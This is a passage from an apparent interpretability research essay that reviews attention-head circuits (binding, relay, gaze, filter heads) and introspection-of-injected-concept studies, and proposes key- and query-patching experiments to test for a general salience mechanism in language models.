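A later experiment helps explain why masking gaze heads can have so little effect. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They found 32 gaze heads by copying queries between prompts instead of measuring attention. When they blocked these heads from attending to the image, 88 per cent of answers stayed correct, because the tokens between "star" and the answer had also received information about the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 3 per cent stayed correct. An ablation that left the trace of aquariums intact would be just as hard to interpret, because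 the concept could have reached the copied sentence by a second route.

### How a question becomes a pointer

In the same experiments, Gandikota and colleagues traced most of the path from a request to the attention it causes. They built pairs of prompts in which each kind of information a patch could carry would make the model answer with a different letter, so the answer showed which kind the patch had carried.

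At the word "star", "binding heads" compare the request with the image. Their queries contain the shape to find, and the keys of the image tokens contain the shape in each panel. When the researchers replaced the queries of eight heads with those from a prompt about hearts, the model gave the letter in the heart in 81 per cent of cases. When they replaced the image keys that eight heads read with keys from another image, the model used that image's layout in 83 per cent of cases.

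The result is a pointer to a panel, stored at the word "star". Sixteen "relay heads" copy the pointer through their values to the token just before the answer. There it enters the queries of the gaze heads, which attend to the panel and copy the letter. Blocking the relay heads from attending to the text left only 8 per cent of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8 per cent when random heads were blocked.

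The model stores the selection on later tokens and uses it to form queries, because the image tokens come before the question and cannot carry a tag that depends on it. Lindsey's reward prompts would need a similar arrangement, because "rewarded" or "punished" comes after "aquariums". A token at the end of the prompt could hold a pointer to "aquariums", relay heads could copy the pointer to each token of the copied sentence, and queries there could use it to retrieve the concept.

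The model can also avoid returning to panels it has already listed. When several panels match, it lists their letters from left to right and keeps track of its place in the strip. Changing the gaze heads' queries to point at a panel not yet listed moved the answer to that panel in 88 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.6 per cent for a panel already listed. The image tokens come before the answers, so they can't record which panels have been listed, and this avoidance must depend on later tokens.

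In one experiment, the prompt added a request to list the letters from right to left, which is much like an instruction about attention. Sixteen heads attended to this request and reversed the order in which the model selected panels. Blocking those heads from attending to the request restored the usual order in 98 per cent of cases, while blocking all the other heads instead left the order reversed in 98 per cent.

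Gandikota and Bau had found a simpler version of such a signal. Adding one direction to the residual stream at any one layer from 20 to 28 made the model read a comic strip backwards. They tried to make similar directions for all 720 orders of six panels, but only the one for reversing worked well. This suggests that a single direction can encode a general rule such as reversal, but that selecting a particular panel requires a pointer.

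A pointer encodes which panel to use, but the experiments don't show that it can also encode how much attention to give that panel, as a general salience mechanism would. The model also needs the panel for its next answer. A general mechanism would have to keep a concept like aquariums active even though the model never has to mention it.

### Do the same heads work on different tasks?

The circuits differ in where they keep the information that selects a token:

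| Heads | Where the selecting information is | Is there a mark on the attended token? | Do they respond to a request? | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast heads | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Copy many concepts |
| S-inhibition heads | Queries of other heads | No | No, to a repeated name | One kind of sentence |
| Filter heads | Queries | A separate flag, if the question comes first | Yes | Selecting by meaning |
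| Text-dependent sinks | Tags that values write and keys can carry | Yes, in the two-layer example | Unknown | Separating parts of a text |
| Contextual heads | Unknown; adding vectors to queries and keys changes their attention | Unknown | Yes, to a question | Question answering, with mixed results elsewhere |
| Receiver heads | Unknown | Possibly | Unknown | Written reasoning |
| Binding, relay and gaze heads | A pointer on later tokens, then queries | No | Yes | Finding and listing parts of an image |

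Only the flags and the sink tags mark tokens the way Lindsey proposes. The flags respond to a request, but the evidence for them comes from tasks that involve selecting items from lists. The sink tags work without a request. In the cases researchers have traced in detail, a request affects attention mostly through the queries.

Models reuse some heads for related tasks. The binding heads that find a shape also find a color, and largely the same heads later match each letter the model has written to its panel. Filter heads work for several kinds of selection and in several languages.

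The heads used for less similar tasks overlap less. Only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads in Llama-3.2-3B were also among its top 20 "retrieval heads", which copy words from the prompt into the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried three other known types of heads in place of filter heads, and the best type selected the right item in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for filter heads. These results favor several specialized circuits over a single one, but the comparisons include only a few of the known types of heads. Many of these circuits could share the broadcast heads as a step, since broadcast heads copy a wide range of concepts. However, Gurnee and colleagues identified the broadcast heads in Claude, while the other circuits were found in models with public weights.

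## What experiments would show a general salience mechanism?

A general salience mechanism would mark a concept as worth attending to in the same way whether an instruction, a reward or an ordinary task made it important. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on multiple-choice questions, lists and images. Two further tests could use the copying experiment on an open-weight model. One would change the keys and queries separately, and the other would check whether a signal found with instructions also works for rewards. Nobody appears to have run either test.

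### What would count as general?

The word "general" is only useful if some result could rule it out. A general mechanism would have to meet four conditions:

- One direction, or a small fixed set of directions, carries the difference between "think" and "don't think". This fails if every prompt needs its own direction.
- Adding the signal strengthens the trace of the thinking word, and removing it closes most of the gap. This fails if the signal merely accompanies the trace.
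- The same signal works, without any refitting, for instructions, rewards and ordinary tasks such as finding a fact in a document. This fails if it works only on the kind of prompt that researchers derived it from.
- The signal does not depend on the concept, so whatever marks aquariums can also mark volcanoes. This fails if the signal is mostly information about aquariums.

A mechanism could meet only some of these conditions. For example, a signal that worked for every instruction and word, but not for rewards, would be a mechanism for following instructions. Researchers would also need to set thresholds in advance, such as closing at least half of the gap, because almost any change to a model has some effect.

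The conditions leave open whether the signal is in the keys or the queries. Lindsey's tag is the key-side version.

### A related ability that researchers have traced

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model notices an injected concept. They added concept vectors for 500 words to layer 37 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the standard prompt, the model never reported an injected thought when there was none.

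The simplest explanation was that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model output "yes". To test this, the team divided the concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and took the direction between the two groups' averages. They replaced each concept's component along that direction with one from the other group. Detection of the often-detected concepts fell from 66 to 39 per cent. But when the team kept that component and replaced everything else, detection fell almost as far, to 44 per cent, so the direction accounted for only part of the model's ability to detect these concepts.

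They next looked for the components responsible. They replaced the output of the feed-forward network, one layer at a time, with its average from runs without an injection. This had the largest effect at layer 45, where detection fell from 39 to 24 per cent. No attention layer had much effect.

Within the feed-forward networks, the team found "gate" features that promote the answer "No". Features in earlier layers, which they call "evidence carriers", respond to an injected concept and suppress the gates. When a concept was injected, resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When no concept was injected, setting the gates to the values they have during an injection raised detection to at most 25.1 per cent, so the gates alone only partly reproduce the effect.

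Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on a common set of gates. The general part of this circuit is therefore its later stage. A search limited to the earlier stage would have found hundreds of thousands of features, each with a small effect. Instructions and rewards could likewise work through different earlier steps and share only the last one.

Attention probably matters more in the copying experiment than in Lindsey's version of the injection task, where the injection continues while the model answers, so the information does not have to move between tokens. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, so the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect them later only by attending to stored keys and values. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the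 prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false positives rose by 0.6 percentage points.

The model could also partly identify the concept from among nine. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the document. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits.

### Explaining an attention score

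To find a salience tag, researchers need to know why a head gives a token a high score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score into parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of a fairly small number of features, many of which people can label. If $f_a$ are the features at the position that forms the query and $g_b$ those at the position with the key, the score is approximately

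$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

plus terms for constant biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term pairs one feature in the query with one in the key, and the largest terms are a candidate explanation of the score. In the copying experiment, one could list them for a head that attends from "clock" to "aquariums" and see which ones change between "think" and "don't think".

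In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose 1776, 1945 or 1865 as the year the Second World War ended. A fairly small set of heads carried the answer, and their attention scores depended on a "correct answer" feature in the keys at 1945. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt was a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by weakening the feature in the keys of the right option and strengthening it in the keys of a wrong option.

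This is the closest published result to a movable key-side tag. The feature meets the condition of changing attention, but it marks the "correct answer", which is a much narrower property than "worth attending to", and the answer is something the model is about to write.

The method has several weak points. It explains attention scores rather than attention weights, so it can miss cases where a token gains weight because other tokens' scores fell, and researchers have to look for these cases by hand. The features also leave part of each activation unexplained, which hid some of the steps that produced the "correct answer" feature in the multiple-choice example. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds information that the residual stream does not contain. A salience signal spread thinly over many features would be hard to recognize in any list of pairs.

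Similar tools exist for open-weight models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* covers Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. It locates the ones that filter heads use for categories in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The method compares contrasting prompts, so researchers could apply it directly to "think" and "don't think".

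### Separating where heads attend from what they copy

A change to an earlier activation can affect a head's output in two ways. If the head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, with weights $\alpha_j$ and copied vectors $v_j$, a small change to it is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \, dv_j + \sum_j d\alpha_j \, v_j$$

The left-hand sum comes from copying different content, and the right-hand sum comes from attending to different places. The standard J-lens includes both. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a version with frozen attention, which sets the right-hand sum to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating the directions from this version sometimes had a larger effect on the model's output.

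A pure key-side tag acts only through the right-hand sum. Comparing the standard and frozen lenses would probably reveal little of its effect, because both average over texts. A better test is to calculate the derivative for a single prompt and measure how changing each key affects the trace of aquariums. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* suggests masking out each position's effect on itself when building the lens, so that all remaining effects have to pass through attention.

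Derivatives also underestimate the effect of large shifts in score. If a head gives a token 1 per cent of its attention, that weight changes at a rate of $\alpha(1-\alpha) = 0.0099$ per unit of score. At that rate, a shift of 2 would raise the weight to about 3 per cent, but the true value is 6.9 per cent. Derivatives are useful for finding candidate positions, but measuring a tag's full effect requires changing the keys.

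### Finding the heads that carry the word

Gemma-3-27B is a good model for the experiments because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues have studied imagined objects in it, Macar and colleagues have traced a related circuit, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026) provides a ready-made lens. A much smaller model would be risky. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports poor results that barely changed when the lens was made from 150 texts instead of 30.

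Researchers would first repeat the copying experiment with instructions, rewards and bare mentions. They should measure the activation's projection onto the concept vector as well as the cosine between the two, because other content in the activation can lower the cosine even when the projection stays the same.

They could then calculate how much each head adds to the trace. Let $m_j$ be the length along the aquarium vector that a head would add if it attended only to prompt token $j$. Its actual contribution is $\alpha_{ij} m_j$. With subscripts 1 for "think" and 0 for "don't think", the difference between the two runs splits exactly into two parts:

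$$\alpha_1 m_1 - \alpha_0 m_0 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)\frac{m_1 + m_0}{2} + (m_1 - m_0)\frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_0}{2}$$

The left-hand part is due to attention and the right-hand part to copied content. For example, suppose the weight is 0.07 and $m$ is 20 under "think", while the weight is 0.02 and $m$ is 16 under "don't think". The contributions are 1.40 and 0.32, so the difference is 1.08. Attention accounts for 0.90 of it and copied content for 0.18.

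Repeating the calculation with vectors for unrelated words and with random vectors of the same length would identify heads that copy everything. If a head carries the word just as strongly when the prompt only mentions it, the head is not responding to the instruction.

Ramnauth and Scassellati have done part of this step by comparing attention between prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, head 4 in layer 14 gave the words for a concept 6.8 percentage points more attention when the prompt forbade the concept than when the prompt asked for it. A tag that steers heads away from forbidden concepts would reduce this attention, although this head might help the model check for those concepts. Average attention across all heads did not differ significantly between forbidding the concept and forbidding something unrelated, so it is unclear how specific such responses are to the forbidden concept.

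Ablating the candidate heads would show whether the trace depends on them, but other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to alter the inputs of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads to change the model's behavior. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. So researchers should run each ablation both with and without freezing the remaining heads.

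### Changing only the keys, then only the queries

The next experiment would transfer the keys at the instruction from a "think" run into a "don't think" run, in the heads that carry the word, and leave the queries and values unchanged. If a key-side tag causes the gap, the trace of aquariums should rise most of the way to its "think" level. Researchers would then transfer only the queries at the copied tokens, and finally only the values. They should also repeat each transfer in the opposite direction to see whether the trace falls.

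The separate effects need not add up to the whole gap. If $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ are the changes in query and key, their dot product changes by

$$\Delta q \cdot k + q \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k$$

The last term appears only when both the keys and the queries change. If transferring both had a large effect, but transferring either alone had little, that would mean the model marks the word and also adjusts its queries to match the mark.

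"Don't think" is longer than "Think", so the later words are in different positions and their keys are not directly comparable. Wordings such as "Always think about aquariums" and "Never think about aquariums" could avoid this if the model's vocabulary has a single token for each opening word. The experiment also needs these controls:

- keys from another "don't think" run, which should have no effect;
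- keys from a bare mention, to separate the instruction from the word;
- random changes of equal size;
- the trace of an unrelated word, such as "cathedrals", which should not rise.

Such patching can put a model into a state that no text would produce, with keys from one prompt and values from another. Lindsey warns similarly that models never encounter concept injection in training. The model may then respond to how unusual the activation is rather than to its content. For instance, when Macar and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations strongly in either direction along a concept vector, the most important gate feature became less active.

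Researchers can reduce this risk by using activations from real prompts, increasing the change gradually, and checking that the patched activations have ordinary lengths and that the model still copies accurately. But random directions may be too easy a comparison. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared random directions with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the components had surprisingly large effects. In Qwen3-14B, the components matched the J-lens directions after the fifth. A candidate salience direction should therefore also outperform principal components.

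### Does the instruction's signal work for rewards?

All of Lindsey's main prompts end with "Don't write anything else." These tokens come after both the instruction and the promised reward, so their keys could carry a signal about either. For each head that carries the word, researchers could average the keys at these tokens over many thinking words and sentences, and subtract:

$$u = \bar{k}_{\text{think}} - \bar{k}_{\text{don't think}}$$

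Researchers would derive $u$ from half of the words and test it on the other half. Then they would add $u$, unchanged, to the keys at the same tokens in the "punished" prompt. A direction taken from the queries at the copied tokens would need the same test.

Suppose the trace has a cosine of 0.120 under "think" and 0.110 under "rewarded", and that the other two prompts give the results below. **All of these numbers are invented.**

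| Prompt | No change | Instruction's direction added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't think | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Punished | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.047 |

The gap between "think" and "don't think" is 0.080. The direction raises the trace by 0.040 more than a random direction does, so it closes 50 per cent of that gap. For rewards, the gap is 0.070 and the corresponding increase is 0.028, or 40 per cent. The share of the instruction's effect that transfers to rewards is therefore

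$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 80\%$$

If the "punished" trace had risen only to 0.050, the direction would have closed about 4 per cent of the reward gap and the transfer would be about 9 per cent, which would favor separate signals. The transfer ratio becomes unreliable if the direction closes little of the instruction gap, so researchers should report both percentages and recalculate the ratio over many random samples of words and sentences.

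The direction might instead represent negation or pleasantness. Lindsey's control prompts can test for this, because they contain negations or threats without giving the model a reason to avoid the word. Activation along a salience direction should differ much less between these prompts and their positive versions than between "think" and "don't think".

Even perfect transfer would show only that the model uses the same signal to keep the concept active in response to rewards and instructions. Rewards could still be working as polite instructions.

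### Moving the mark to another word

To test whether the signal depends on the concept, researchers could use the prompt "Think about aquariums, not volcanoes, while you write the sentence." They would derive a direction from the keys of many thinking words and swap the two words' components along it. If this direction is a general tag, the trace of volcanoes should rise and that of aquariums should fall, while the trace of a third word, such as "cathedrals", stays the same. Swapping components along a random direction should have a much smaller effect.

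The experiments should also use different kinds of words. For another experiment, Lindsey compiled lists of concrete nouns, abstract nouns, verbs, countries and famous people, with 50 entries in each. If the mechanism is general, a direction derived from concrete nouns such as "lamps" should also work for "betrayal" and "whispering".

A failure would not rule out a general mechanism, because a later token might hold a pointer to the thinking word, like those Gandikota and colleagues found for images. To test for such a pointer, researchers could patch the end of the instruction with activations from a prompt that reverses the roles of the two words. If there is a pointer, the model should then represent volcanoes more strongly, even though the keys of both words are unchanged.

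### Putting the reward before the word

In Lindsey's reward prompts, "aquariums" comes before "rewarded" or "punished", so its key is the same in both versions. Transferring only that key should have no effect, so if the trace changes, there is a mistake in the code.

Reversing the order gives "You will be rewarded if you think about aquariums while you write the sentence." The key of "aquariums" can then reflect the reward, because the reward comes first. The direct instruction can also put the word first, as in "Aquariums: think about them while you write the sentence."

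Researchers would repeat the key and query patches on all four kinds of prompt. If the queries account for the gap in every case, one query-side mechanism could explain all four. If the key of "aquariums" matters whenever the instruction or reward comes first, and the queries matter otherwise, the model has at least two ways of producing the same trace. Testing a bare mention in each position would show how much of any difference comes from changing the word's distance from the copied sentence.

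### Retrieval, summaries and writing

The signal should also appear in tasks that do not tell the model to think about something in particular. To test this in retrieval, researchers could write two passages and, for each, a question that only that passage answers. They would then give the model each question followed by both passages. The direction should be stronger in the keys of the relevant passage. Because each passage is relevant to one question and irrelevant to the other, its topic alone could not explain the difference. Adding the direction to the irrelevant passage should make the model use that passage more.

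For summaries, researchers could add the direction to a sentence that a model normally leaves out of a 20-word summary and see whether the model now includes that sentence. Adding the direction to a different sentence, or a random direction to the same one, should not have this effect.

To test writing, researchers could remove the direction while the model writes an essay on aquariums. The trace should weaken, and the essay should stray from the topic more often. The experiment needs to measure the trace as well as the words, because other heads can stop a model from writing a word. For example, Mann and colleagues mention a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that makes forbidden words less likely.

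### Removing the signal

If the same signal serves all these tasks, removing it should reduce the gaps for instructions and rewards and make the model worse at finding relevant text, but grammar and simple classification should remain largely intact. Removing random directions or principal components of equal size should harm retrieval less.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a comparable set of tests after removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Even the most extensive removal barely affected how well the model classified sentiment, judged grammar, or answered questions by extracting the answer from a passage. Accuracy on two-step reasoning, however, fell to nearly zero.

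When extracting answers, the model must have found the relevant part of the passage without the strongest contents of its J-space, so a salience tag that helps with retrieval is probably elsewhere. The same team found that J-lens directions align much more strongly with the weights that determine what attention heads copy than with those that determine where they attend. A search for a salience signal should therefore start with the keys and queries rather than the words that the lens displays.

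### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Patch that moves the gap | Instruction's direction used on rewards | Mark moved to another word | Reward placed before the word | Signal removed in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General key-side tag | Keys | Transfers | That word becomes active | The thinking word itself can now carry the tag | The model uses relevant text less |
| General query-side control | Queries | Transfers, if taken from the queries | Little effect | Queries still account for the gap | The model uses relevant text less |
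| Indiscriminate copying | Neither | Does not transfer | Little effect | No change | Little effect |
| Preparation to speak | Either | Transfers | That word becomes active and the model is readier to say it | No change | The model strays from set topics |
| Several narrow circuits | Depends on the prompt | Transfers little | Works for some prompts only | May change | One task suffers and others do not |

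A model preparing to mention a concept could also use a tag or query-side control, so preparation needs a separate test. Researchers could let the model write freely after it has copied the sentence. If adding the signal strengthens the trace but does not make the model more likely to mention aquariums, preparation is a poor explanation for the trace.

The easiest informative experiment is probably to patch the keys and then the queries in both the instruction and reward prompts, because this doesn't require finding a direction first. If the keys account for one gap and the queries for the other, researchers would have to look for a shared signal in a later step, like the one Macar and colleagues found for injected concepts, or accept that there are two mechanisms.
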